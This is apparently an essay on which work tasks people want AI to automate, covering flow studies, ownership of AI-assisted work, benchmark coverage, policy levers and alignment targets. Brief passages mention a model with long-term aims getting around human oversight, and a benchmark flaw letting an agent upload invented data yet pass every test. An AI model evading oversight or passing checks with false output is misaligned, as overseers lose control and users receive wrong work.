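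*Job Satisfaction and Optimal Experience in a Swedish Governmental Administration* gives three conditions for optimal experience: clear goals, immediate feedback, and a balance between the challenge and the person's skill. A phone call at the dental practice meets the first two, because the receptionist wants to find a slot and hears at once whether it suits the caller. The third depends on the call. After six years she can book a routine check-up with little thought, but fitting a frightened patient into a full day may take all her skill.

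To produce flow, a task also has to feel challenging to the person doing it. Moneta cites research on expert chess players that found a correlation of only −0.39 between how challenging a game felt and the player's rating advantage over the opponent. If ratings predict so little about how challenging a chess game feels, a developer probably can't tell from an O\*NET description whether a task produces flow.

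Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 workers for a week. Pagers went off at random moments, and the workers recorded what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers counted a moment as flow if both the challenge and the skill involved were above that person's own average.

According to Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, a summary of Csikszentmihalyi's account, people were in flow 54% of the time at work and 18% of the time in leisure. Both challenge and skill were below average 16% of the time at work and 52% of the time in leisure. Managers were in flow for 64% of their working time, and even blue-collar workers were in flow for 47%. People in flow described themselves as more active, creative and concentrated. Yet people were more likely at work than in leisure to say they would rather be doing something else, even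 when they were in flow.

This result, which psychologists call the paradox of work, casts doubt on task surveys. Wanting to be elsewhere is much like wanting AI to take over, and these workers often wanted to be elsewhere at moments they otherwise described as good. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suspected that people judge their desires by the social convention that work is something to escape, rather than by how they feel.

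### What later studies found

Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, were reluctant to accept this explanation. They pointed out that the 1989 study had inferred flow from challenge and skill without measuring it directly. Work usually demands more of people than watching television does, so this method will tend to find flow at work. They also thought that asking people whether they would rather be doing something else was a poor test of motivation, because someone may like her work and still prefer the date she has planned for the evening.

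In 4,504 reports over a week, 100 employees in Germany directly rated ten aspects of flow, such as concentration and a sense of control. Average flow, on a scale from 1 to 7, was only slightly higher at work (5.28) than in active leisure such as sport or seeing friends (5.20). It was 4.33 in passive leisure such as television.

The table gives averages for some of the activities, all on scales from 1 to 7. Tension covers feeling stressed, annoyed, nervous or worried.

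| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Creative hobbies, including gardening | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Main tasks of the job | 5.40 | 4.98 | 2.97 |
| Routine work, such as sorting post | 5.01 | 4.75 | 2.96 |
| Housekeeping | 4.93 | 4.89 | 3.04 |
| Television, films and music | 4.35 | 5.21 | 2.38 |
| Resting | 4.25 | 5.31 | 2.26 |
| Waiting | 3.61 | 4.54 | 3.36 |

People were happier and less tense during leisure than at work, so it makes sense that they often wished they weren't working. The paradox depends on treating flow as the best measure of how well a moment is going. Someone who cares more about being happy and relaxed than about flow isn't mistaken about her own feelings when she asks AI to do her paperwork.

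The figures for routine work are the most useful for task surveys. Sorting post absorbed people much more than television did, but they were less happy doing it than doing almost anything else. A worker who remembers only how unhappy the task made her will overlook how much it absorbed her.

How much she gains from losing the task also depends on what she does instead. The averages suggest that she would be happier and more absorbed if she spent the time on the main tasks of her job, but she might be worse off on both counts if she spent it waiting for software to finish. The averages are only a rough guide, because they compare different moments in people's weeks and don't show what happens when somebody's job changes. The sample also included many scientists and office staff but few manual workers.

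When Engeser and Baumann controlled for how much people felt was at stake, in an exploratory analysis, the small difference in flow between work and active leisure disappeared. People may become absorbed in work partly because the result matters, and that is hard to recreate once a machine produces the result.

Questionnaires give a different picture. Moneta describes one that presents descriptions of flow and asks whether people recognize the experience. In one sample of British workers, 32.7% said they had never had it. When Moneta asked people who had experienced flow for their best example, more than 58% named a leisure activity. Both results could be right, because pagers catch many mild episodes while a questionnaire prompts people to recall their most intense ones. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* still concludes that flow is generally higher at work.

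### What people overlook

A dull task may help a worker in ways that have little to do with how it feels. A receptionist might happily give up routine bookings, then find after software takes them over that they had given her a rest between difficult calls, which now come one after another. She had also learned patients' names from the bookings, and now she greets people whose names she doesn't know. A survey with separate questions about each task won't detect these benefits, because they come from how the task fits into the rest of her day.

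Engeser and Baumann also thought the order of activities matters, since too much challenge without rest becomes unpleasant. They expected flow at work to make people happier in the leisure time that followed, but found no effect. Participants reported about two hours apart, so the researchers could have missed a brief effect.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have studied errors in affective forecasting, their term for predicting one's own feelings. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years, but people who had already been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had got it.

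One explanation is that people focus on the event and forget what else will affect their mood. They also underestimate how well they will cope. If the same is true of tasks, workers will overestimate how happy they would be to lose the tasks they hate and how much they would miss the ones they love.

The study is a limited guide to automation. It compared one group's predictions with another group's experience, and a question about general happiness can miss a loss that people still regret. Assistant professors also think about tenure a great deal, while a receptionist may never have thought about what she gets from her routine calls. The study suggests that people overestimate losses they anticipate, but it doesn't test whether they underestimate losses they haven't thought of.

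People may also fail to predict how much making something will lead them to value it. In *The IKEA Effect*, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) had people fold origami and then bid to keep it. The makers bid 23 cents on average for their own work, close to the 27 cents that people offered for origami by experts. Other people offered only 5 cents for the makers' work.

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* applies the idea to AI. A program that produces a complete song with one click gives the user little reason to feel she made it. But Norton and his colleagues measured what people would pay for an object after making it, not whether they enjoyed making it or would choose to do it again. The amounts were also very small. Someone's willingness to pay an extra 18 cents for a paper crane they folded is weak evidence that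 they would want to keep writing the office's monthly report.

Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that people usually avoid effort but sometimes value a thing more because it was hard, or seek out effort for its own sake. Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022) showed that people can learn to seek out effort. They rewarded some participants for the effort they put into a memory task, and gave others rewards that didn't depend on effort. Everyone then chose how difficult their math problems would be, knowing there was no further reward. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder problems.

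So a worker who says today that she wants to avoid hard work may not know that she could come to enjoy it. But the experiment tested whether people preferred slightly harder math soon after a reward, and doesn't show that they miss hard work when it disappears from their jobs. People also developed the taste for effort because they were paid for it, so that taste might fade if employers stopped rewarding effort.

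### Motivation and ownership when people use AI

Experiments with generative AI test more directly what people lose. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on four by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, in which 3,500 participants did realistic tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without it. ChatGPT improved performance on the first task, but when its users moved on to the second, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

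The researchers think AI made people feel disconnected from their work because they weren't fully in charge of the result. That may be right, but the drop came when people worked without AI, so it may partly show that they had found an easier way to do something they never much liked. Washing clothes by hand would presumably feel more tedious to someone who had just used a washing machine, and we wouldn't conclude that the machine had harmed her.

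An experiment described by Penn State helps to separate these explanations because it varied how people used AI. About 270 professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations. Some wrote unaided, some copied text from AI, and some wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it. Copying reduced people's confidence in their abilities, their sense of ownership and the meaning they found in the work. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower when they went back to writing without AI. The group that drafted first also used AI but largely avoided these losses, which counts against the washing-machine explanation, at least as a full account.

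Skilled people may lose the most from automation. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that a passive role in the early creative stages of a task can lower satisfaction and quality, and that stronger writers may suffer more from it. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, cite evidence that experts lose more of their sense of ownership than novices do. An average over all workers would therefore understate the loss for those who have spent longest learning the task.

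Carson and colleagues ran three experiments with 651 people in the US and UK. AI-assisted creative work was associated with less authenticity, positive feeling and intrinsic motivation than work done alone, and with more guilt, shame and disgust. But the guilt may come from other people's disapproval of AI use, which could change as AI becomes more common. In a study described by Brookings, labeling advertising slogans as AI-generated made people find the task slightly less meaningful and made them less willing to contribute, even though they hadn't worked with AI.

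### Which AI-assisted work feels like one's own

For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Whether a task felt like their own depended mainly on who had led the process. A respondent who had only approved AI's suggestions wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." People also didn't feel they owned writing that sounded nothing like them or code they couldn't understand. Some felt more ownership after AI had failed badly, because rejecting its version helped them work out what they wanted.

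However, people didn't have to do everything themselves to own a task. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they didn't own. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and AI let them do it. Many of the tasks people didn't own were routine emails, lookups and formatting. One respondent described hers as a task she "would have rather not have had to do in the first place."

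Losing ownership of such an email hardly seems to matter. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low ownership score that automation has gone wrong unless the person wanted to own the task. The evidence is also limited, since only 52 people completed the survey. Most came through the researchers' own networks, and many were heavy AI users.

People who feel fine about using AI may not notice some of what they lose. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students performed better with ChatGPT but retained less and felt less ownership of the result. A student who only sees her grade improve has no reason to miss the practice until she needs the skill. Earlier research described in the paper found that people sometimes claim authorship of AI-generated text they don't feel they own, so claiming credit for a result isn't good evidence that someone valued making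 it.

### Satisfaction over a longer period

Most of these experiments lasted for a task or two, and people might get used to AI or grow more dissatisfied with it over time. Kares et al. followed 18 psychology graduate students for 13 weeks as they wrote and analyzed data with and without ChatGPT. The students felt less control and responsibility when they used it. An earlier experiment by the same researchers also found less enjoyment, but the longer study's abstract doesn't list this result. Eighteen students are too few to settle whether enjoyment recovers.

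How people feel about working with AI may depend on their role. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked with AI directly as a teammate, helped make the decisions and stayed accountable for the outcome. This fits the experiment in which people who drafted first largely avoided the losses. But people with interesting jobs and good managers may also be more likely to work with AI this way, so a study that doesn't assign roles at random could make such teamwork look better than it is.

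Many workers in WORKBank wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work, which is another forecast. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who saved more time with AI didn't report larger increases in output, and the paper suggests that some of the saved time went into leisure instead. A worker may be pleased with that, but it isn't what most of the WORKBank respondents expected.

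In a widely cited 2024 study, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had made materials scientists at a large company more productive but that 82% of them had become less satisfied with their work. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research, so the study can't be used as evidence for either claim.

### Being glad to lose a familiar task

People can also make the opposite mistake and want to keep a task they would be glad to lose. A receptionist may rate phone calls at 1 because she has always answered the phone and can't picture the day without it. The tenure experiment gives more reason to suspect this mistake than to suspect that people overlook what tasks do for them, because the assistant professors overestimated how bad being denied tenure would be.

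The origami experiment gives another reason. An employee may want to keep writing her monthly reports partly because she overrates them, thinking they are nearly as good as an expert's. Her wish needn't be irrational, since she may enjoy having made something. But if she wants to keep the task because she thinks her colleagues value the reports, it would be worth asking them whether they do.

Experience may make people more willing to hand over a task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who had already used AI for a particular task wanted more of that task automated, even after the researchers allowed for trust and expected savings. Perhaps they had found that they didn't miss the task, or they may equally have tried AI first on the tasks they already disliked.

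None of this shows that either mistake is common enough to reverse the results of task surveys. People's stated wishes are probably most reliable for paperwork they do alone and already do well, because there is less to overlook. There is more reason to doubt them when a task involves other people or helps maintain a skill, whether people want to automate the task or keep it.

### Who may correct a stated wish

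Suppose several studies found that receptionists who asked to have their phone calls automated later regretted it. A developer would then have to decide how much weight to give the same request from the next receptionist.

One option is to trust people who have done the job both with and without automation. John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* proposes a similar test for comparing two pleasures, which is to ask people who know both. This is a good place to start, but experience changes people as well as informing them. A receptionist who hasn't taken a call for two years may prefer the software because she has lost confidence on the phone. The colleague who missed the calls most may have quit, so she won't be asked.

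Another option is to use informed preference, meaning what the receptionist would want if she knew the relevant facts. The developer could tell her what earlier users had gained and lost and then ask her again, which leaves the decision with her. But the company selling the software could choose which facts she hears, and no description fully conveys what a quieter day feels like.

Relying on experts is riskier. A psychologist with flow data might tell an employer to keep a demanding task in the receptionist's job even though she wants to be rid of it. Moneta points out that some people choose undemanding jobs to save energy for climbing or sailing at the weekend. Trying to give them more flow at work could leave them worse off. Flow is also only one good among several, and measuring it doesn't show that it should outweigh happiness or rest, or that it makes the work an achievement.

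Correcting someone's stated preference becomes paternalism when it overrides their choice for their own good. A laboratory would be paternalistic if it refused to build booking software because it believed receptionists would miss the calls, when they had clearly said they wouldn't. Refusing because patients want to talk to a person might be right or wrong, but it wouldn't be paternalistic towards the receptionists.

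Paternalism can favor automation too. An employer may automate a task that a worker wants to keep and tell her that she will soon be glad. She may well be, but the employer also saves money, which is more reason to distrust the prediction.

Developers and employers can usually help people avoid mistakes without overruling them. A practice could let its receptionist try the call-answering software for six months, with the option of taking the calls back at the same pay. Such trials matter most for tasks that are hard to resume after a long break, because six months gives people time to notice whether they miss the work, probably without losing the skill. If she still wants the software after that, the belief that she ought to miss the calls is a poor reason to take it away.

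### A trial that would tell us more

A better study would follow the same people before, during and after automation. Researchers could recruit 60 dental practices, give software that answers the phone to a random half, and give it to the others a year later. The practices would guarantee everyone's pay and hours for the year, so that fear of losing income wouldn't affect their answers.

Before the software arrived, every receptionist would rate how much she wanted it and predict how satisfied she would be after a year. During the year, the researchers would message her at random moments to ask what she was doing, how absorbed she was and how she felt. They would also record what replaced the calls, because a receptionist who now greets patients is in a different position from one who processes bills. They would keep in touch with anyone who quit. After a year, each receptionist with the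 software could choose to take her calls back.

The table shows invented changes in satisfaction, measured on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparison column covers receptionists who had the same original wish but worked in practices that didn't yet have the software. Subtracting their change removes changes that would have happened anyway.

| Original wish | Predicted change | Actual change | Change in comparison group | Effect of the software |
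|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lose the calls | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Keep the calls | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

In this example, both groups greatly overestimated how much losing the calls would affect them, much as the assistant professors did. But the people who wanted to give up the calls were still better off without them, and those who wanted to keep them were worse off. A developer could therefore use such ratings to decide who should get the software, but not to estimate how much difference it would make. If the effects had been reversed, a developer who relied on the ratings would have given the software to the people it harmed.

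To learn whether surveys rank different tasks correctly, researchers would have to repeat the phone-call trial with tasks that differ in how much contact and skill they involve, such as billing or calming nervous patients. They would also need to follow receptionists hired after the software arrived. These receptionists can't miss a task they never did, so researchers would have to let some of them answer the phone for a few months and then ask whether they preferred the job with or without calls.

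## Whether AI development can be steered task by task

A list of the tasks people want automated is useful to developers only if they can act on it, and they might not be able to do much. Developers mostly build general-purpose models, which learn many tasks at once. If the trials showed that receptionists missed talking to frightened callers but were glad to be rid of billing, developers could not simply give a model the ability to do billing and leave out the ability to take calls.

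### How one model learns many tasks

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes business letters, recipes, court rulings, computer code and novels, and a model that predicts them well has learned something about writing each one, without anyone having to decide that AI should write novels. A laboratory could remove the novels, but the model would probably still learn to tell stories from the remaining text.

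Later training is more selective, but skills transfer from one task to another. A model that learns to fix software also learns to follow instructions closely, check its results and try again, and these skills help with reconciling invoices. Occupations also overlap in the skills they need, and *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used this overlap to avoid testing thousands of tasks one by one.

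Laboratories then sell the same model to dentists, banks and novelists, who share the cost of developing it. In Li and colleagues' economic model of automation, when many firms share a system, they can afford a more accurate one and leave less of the task to people. A dentist may therefore get a capable phone agent partly because banks paid for a model that is good at conversation.

Test scores are consistent with this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that models that did well on one usually did well on the others. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found a similar pattern in work tasks. It turned real users' requests into 143 benchmarks, each for one work activity, such as writing code or developing teaching materials,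 and tested ten models. One model had a clear lead on 37 of the benchmarks, and on 35 of those it was the same model.

But scores can rise together without any transfer between tasks. If a laboratory trained its model separately on every task and doubled its budget each year, the model would also improve at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that newer models beat older ones on benchmarks generally, which inflates these correlations. In Krakauer's data, one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. That fell to 64% among models released after laboratories began training specifically for reasoning, though this group had only four models.

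### What targeted training adds

JobBench, the benchmark built from workers' wishes, gives more direct evidence that developers' choices matter. Li and colleagues, who created it, tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version that OpenAI adapted for programming. With the same supporting software, the ordinary version scored 34.3% and the programming version 26.0%. The gap was wider on management tasks, where they scored 26.7% and 14.9%. The programming version did worse even in computing occupations, perhaps because JobBench's tasks involve many documents. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that training for one kind of work can make a model worse at others.

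Targeted effort probably matters most for making AI reliable. In the economic model of automation, firms can start with a general system that is good enough for some tasks, but for many others someone has to pay for more task-specific data or training. If a general model handles nine booking calls in ten, and a dentist won't buy it until it handles ninety-nine in a hundred, she will get what she needs only if a developer thinks dental bookings are worth the extra work.

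Some of the work of fitting AI to particular tasks happens after the laboratory has finished the general model. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studied "skills" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched them to the O\*NET tasks they could automate. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of work that a general agent can load when needed. Someone has to write each skill, and that person could easily start with the paperwork that people most want to hand over.

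### Household robots in late 2026

Chores are the clearest case of a skill that general training doesn't provide. The internet is full of advice on washing dishes, but reading it doesn't teach a machine how hard to grip a wine glass. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that the hands of NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X, can sense touch and control their force. But the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

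People can already buy NEO, a humanoid robot, for about $20,000. However, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian report from October. Another person does the owner's chores remotely, so this is closer to hiring a cleaner than to automation.

Other offers are at an early stage. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reported on humanoid cleaning at €26 an hour. In August, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that companies had only just begun taking pre-orders for machines that do laundry and tidy up. The robot in the headline costs $1,688, but its owners have to teach it tasks. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that startups are starting to test humanoids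 in homes and that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

The person who told Maciejewska that art is easier for AI than dishes was therefore largely right. But the difficulty of physical chores also makes robot development easier to steer than language model development. A language model may learn to write stories as a by-product of learning to write everything else, whereas somebody has to choose to build the hardware and collect the data for a laundry robot. That could change if robot makers find a general training method that works as well for movement as pretraining does for text.

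### Which benchmarks researchers build

Anyone can build a benchmark, and laboratories decide whether to train for it. Wang and colleagues compared existing benchmarks with US employment by having a language model label a sample of 10,288 test tasks with the kinds of work each involved. On 90 tasks that people also checked, agreement was about 90%. They then had another model classify which tasks in each occupation are digital, to see whether a field lacked tests only because its work is physical.

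| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues also looked at skills that cut across occupations. The tests concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which together account for about 5.5% of employment when weighted by how much each job relies on them. Few tests involved dealing with other people, although most jobs do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* summarizes the mismatch by saying that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, which account for 3.5% of jobs. Wang and colleagues' own figure for jobs was higher, but the tests overrepresent these topics by either figure.

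*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 broad work activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. The tests for the other activities can also be weak. For example, the paper lists 21 benchmarks for assisting and caring for others, but many are versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which a high score is poor evidence that AI can comfort a patient.

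New benchmarks can be cheap. *Economic Evaluations* estimates that its own questions cost under $1,000 to produce and GDPval's over $500,000, although it considers GDPval's better. The people who build a benchmark also choose whose wishes it represents. GDPval is based on wages, JobBench on workers' ratings, and BEHAVIOR-1K on a survey about chores.

A benchmark can fail by checking less than the work requires. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined 25 programming tasks, including one that asks an AI agent to upload a list of users. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so an agent could upload invented users and pass. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 tasks, wrong data could pass every test. If a benchmark for medical billing had this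 flaw, developers could get the highest score with software that leaves the receptionist to correct the bills.

JobBench gives credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is right. In May 2026 the best agent scored 45.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, although it had matched or beaten experts on 83.0% of GDPval's tasks. The two tests count success differently, so the lower score doesn't show that AI is half as good at the work people want to hand over, but it does mean laboratories have more room to improve on JobBench.

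Laboratories can ignore a benchmark. Even if they follow it, gains on one task may transfer to others, so a model that gets better at checking facts for reporters may also get better at writing their articles. JobBench also warns that people could misuse it as evidence that AI is ready to replace workers, the opposite of its intended purpose.

### Public grants and prizes

Governments can fund AI development that laboratories neglect. Acemoglu and colleagues included this among nine policy directions they proposed in February 2026 for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes people's skills and expertise more valuable. They specify in a note that they mean market value only. Their policies would therefore serve workers' interest in being well paid, which can differ from workers' wishes about which tasks they do. A tool that made a receptionist's knowledge of billing more valuable could count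 as pro-worker even if she hated billing.

Pro-worker AI can also automate one of a worker's tasks. Food-delivery drivers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, and drivers with hearing impairments got worse reviews. In 2024 one platform gave these drivers a chatbot that handled the calls, which closed the gap in reviews. Automating the calls made the drivers' main skill, delivering food, more valuable.

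The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to influence how AI develops. They would like some of it spent on studying how people and AI can work together, since some combinations do worse than the person or the AI alone. But companies hired nearly 70% of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so they employ most of the people who could do this research.

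Officials and the scientists who advise them control grants, so the public's wishes count only indirectly. A researcher who reviews applications may well prefer an interesting problem to a useful one. Prizes avoid some of these problems because the government names a result and lets many teams compete to achieve it. A robot that can wash up in an unfamiliar kitchen would suit a prize, since people want one and general models don't supply it. But judges have to define success, and they run the same risk of checking too little. Acemoglu and colleagues also doubt that American politics could tolerate the failure of many publicly funded firms.

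### Taxes on labor and capital

The US taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms have too much reason to automate, and they want to make the rates more equal.

Tax rates could affect whether an employer automates a job. Suppose a receptionist earns $20 an hour and her employer pays 25% tax on top, so she costs $25. Software that does the same work costs $22 an hour plus 5% tax, or $23.10, so the employer buys the software. If both tax rates were 15%, the receptionist would cost $23 and the software $25.30, so the employer would keep her.

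Congress could use a general tax to discourage automation, which could preserve the calls that the receptionist enjoys. But the tax would take no account of which tasks people like, so it would equally discourage automating the recording of pay corrections, which payroll clerks are keen to hand over. A tax that varied by task would require officials to check what each program does, and sellers would have a strong incentive to describe software that replaces workers as software that assists them. Neither tax would do much about chores at home, because the people doing them are not on a payroll.

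### What governments and large employers buy

Purchasing is more precise, because a buyer can specify what a product should do and what it should leave to people. Governments are also large buyers. In the United States, public insurance paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues cite electronic health records as a precedent. About 10% of US hospitals had them when a 2009 law introduced payments for adopting them and penalties for not doing so, and nearly all had them within a decade.

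The US patent office may be an example of a government buying AI that helps workers. Its examiners used to spend up to a day sifting through thousands of documents for a single application. The office worked with a contractor on AI that finds documents similar to ones an examiner has already judged relevant, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because it leaves the judgment to the examiner, but they add that it may simply save labor if it only makes people faster at the same work.

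By default, whoever holds the budget decides which AI tools to buy. Before signing a contract, a hospital could ask its nurses which tasks to hand over, but it could also ask its accountants. Large employers can commit to limits on how they use AI, as the Hollywood studios did in their agreement with the Writers Guild.

The buyer's intentions may also change after the sale. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that advises cleaners and checks that they have finished their tasks. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex drivers. The two differ mainly in purpose, and the researchers can't predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant to control workers as well.

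This uncertainty supports AEI's objection that nobody can predict what a technology will do to jobs. Gans has the same doubt about an AI teaching aid that Acemoglu and colleagues favor. The aid might make teachers' expertise more valuable, or it might lower the price of that expertise by letting many more people teach well. He also calls their proposals, which include antitrust enforcement and looser licensing rules, a "laundry list" with no clear link to a particular bias in the market.

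The criticism works well against promises about wages, but less well against a contract requiring nurses, not software, to tell patients their test results, because a hospital can check compliance without forecasting anything.

### Settings that let people keep part of the work

The last way to steer AI task by task is through product design. A writing program could wait for the user's own draft before offering changes, which would suit people who want help but still want to feel the work is theirs. Developers decide whether to include such a setting. Ranjit and colleagues found that one thing workers and developers agreed on was wanting systems that adapt to the individual.

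A setting reflects the user's wishes only if the user controls it. If an office manager can switch off the draft-first option for everybody, the setting reflects the manager's wishes instead. Even a setting the user controls can fail to reflect her wishes without anyone noticing, because people tend to keep the default settings and someone who writes her own drafts may fall behind colleagues who don't.

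Settings also matter to people who want more automation. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimated which tasks current models could speed up substantially, and found little use of Claude for 79% of them. Apart from the limits of chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles to further time savings were privacy and the closed systems that employers use. The medical secretary who can't paste patient records into a chatbot may therefore need secure access from her employer more than a better model.

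### What to decide in training and what to decide in use

Developers can much more easily automate a task people want automated than avoid automating one people want to keep. If workers want AI to take over billing, a laboratory can build environments where models practice it, a startup can connect a model to the billing system, and a government can offer a prize. This work makes AI more likely to do billing well, even if it also improves other abilities.

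Declining to work on a task often does little to prevent its automation. If every developer stopped training models to write stories, models would still get better at it as their general writing improved. A laboratory could train its model to refuse to write stories, but the model would then refuse novelists who want help as well as publishers who want to replace them, and the publishers could use another company's model. Holding back works better for tasks that need their own hardware or data, such as bathing a patient, because models won't learn to do them through general improvement.

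For most work on a computer, then, people who want to keep a task have to do so through the contracts, purchasing rules and settings that govern how AI is used. The receptionist who wants to keep talking to frightened callers needs the dentist to agree to put those calls through to her, because she can't expect a laboratory to build a model that is bad at talking to them.

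## Whether aligning AI with human values includes preserving valued activities

Even if an AI lab can't stop a model from learning to write, it can still decide how the model responds to requests for writing. The model could always produce a finished text, or it could sometimes ask whether the person would rather write it themselves. The right choice depends on what AI should be aligned with.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. Suppose Tom is getting married next month and tells an AI assistant, "Write my wedding speech." The table briefly defines each target and gives an invented response that would fit it.

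| Target | What the AI does | A possible response to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Tom tells it to do | Writes a wedding speech, perhaps forty minutes long and about nobody in particular |
| Expressed intentions | What Tom means | Asks for names and stories, then writes five minutes he can read out |
| Revealed preferences | What his behavior suggests he prefers | Writes the whole speech, because he always sends its draft emails unchanged |
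| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Helps him find his own words, if he would want that on learning that his fiancée does |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Encourages him to write it, if that would be good for his marriage and self-respect |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as Tom or society defines this | Writes it, but perhaps won't help him tell the guests he wrote it alone |

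An AI aligned with Tom's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences would write the speech, while one aligned with his informed preferences, interests or values might have a reason to leave the writing to him. But it might not if he dreads writing and his fiancée doesn't care who wrote the speech, because he would probably want the draft no matter how well informed he was.

Revealed preferences are an especially poor guide here. Gabriel points out that behavior shows little about situations people rarely face, and Tom has never given a wedding speech. People also adapt to their circumstances, so if Tom's teachers told him he couldn't write, he may ask for a speech because he thinks he has no alternative. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough for robust alignment.

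Aligning AI with Tom's interests has a different problem, because an assistant that made him write the speech would sacrifice his autonomy to promote his relationships and self-worth. Most accounts of well-being include all three.

Gabriel prefers principles that combine several targets, such as letting people direct AI as they wish unless this harms others. But because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles they can all accept as fair, rather than to identify the true morality and build it into AI. It remains open whether those principles should protect activities people value, such as speechwriting.

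### The narrow view

On the narrow view, AI is aligned if it does what its user or developer intends, and whether people go on writing speeches is a matter for families, schools and governments. Someone who holds this view can still love writing, just as a printer of wedding invitations can love calligraphy without being responsible for preserving it.

OpenAI comes close to this position in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

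Some people who work on AI safety have another reason to prefer the narrow view. A model with long-term aims for society might try to get around human oversight to achieve them, while a model that only carries out instructions has less reason to. This worry is serious for a model given the job of saving literature, but much less so for one that asks Tom whether he wants to write his own speech.

Under the narrow view, developers still have to understand what users mean, which can require a lot of knowledge about people and their customs. They should also publish enough about how people use their models for others to make policy, because a school board can't respond to a decline in writing that only an AI company can see.

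### The broad view

On the broad view, AI should serve what people value, even when this differs from what they ask for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people form their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what matters to someone but a poor final target for alignment. They propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its role.

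When AI laboratories pay people to compare a model's answers, the raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they would want for themselves.

The right way to help Tom depends on the helper's role. A ghostwriter who set him writing exercises would be bad at her job, and so would a writing tutor who handed him a finished speech. A general-purpose assistant could fill either role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and recognizes that the person's values can take priority over their immediate request. It might ask Tom whether he wants a draft or help finding his own words, and then do as he says.

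Under this proposal, a developer would have to agree on the standards with everyone who has a stake in the role, then train the model to meet them. The majority wouldn't always win. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but the developer might still give the copyright holders a veto out of respect for their claim to the work. Writers could ask for a similar say over requests for new fiction, but losing readers is a weaker complaint than having one's work copied.

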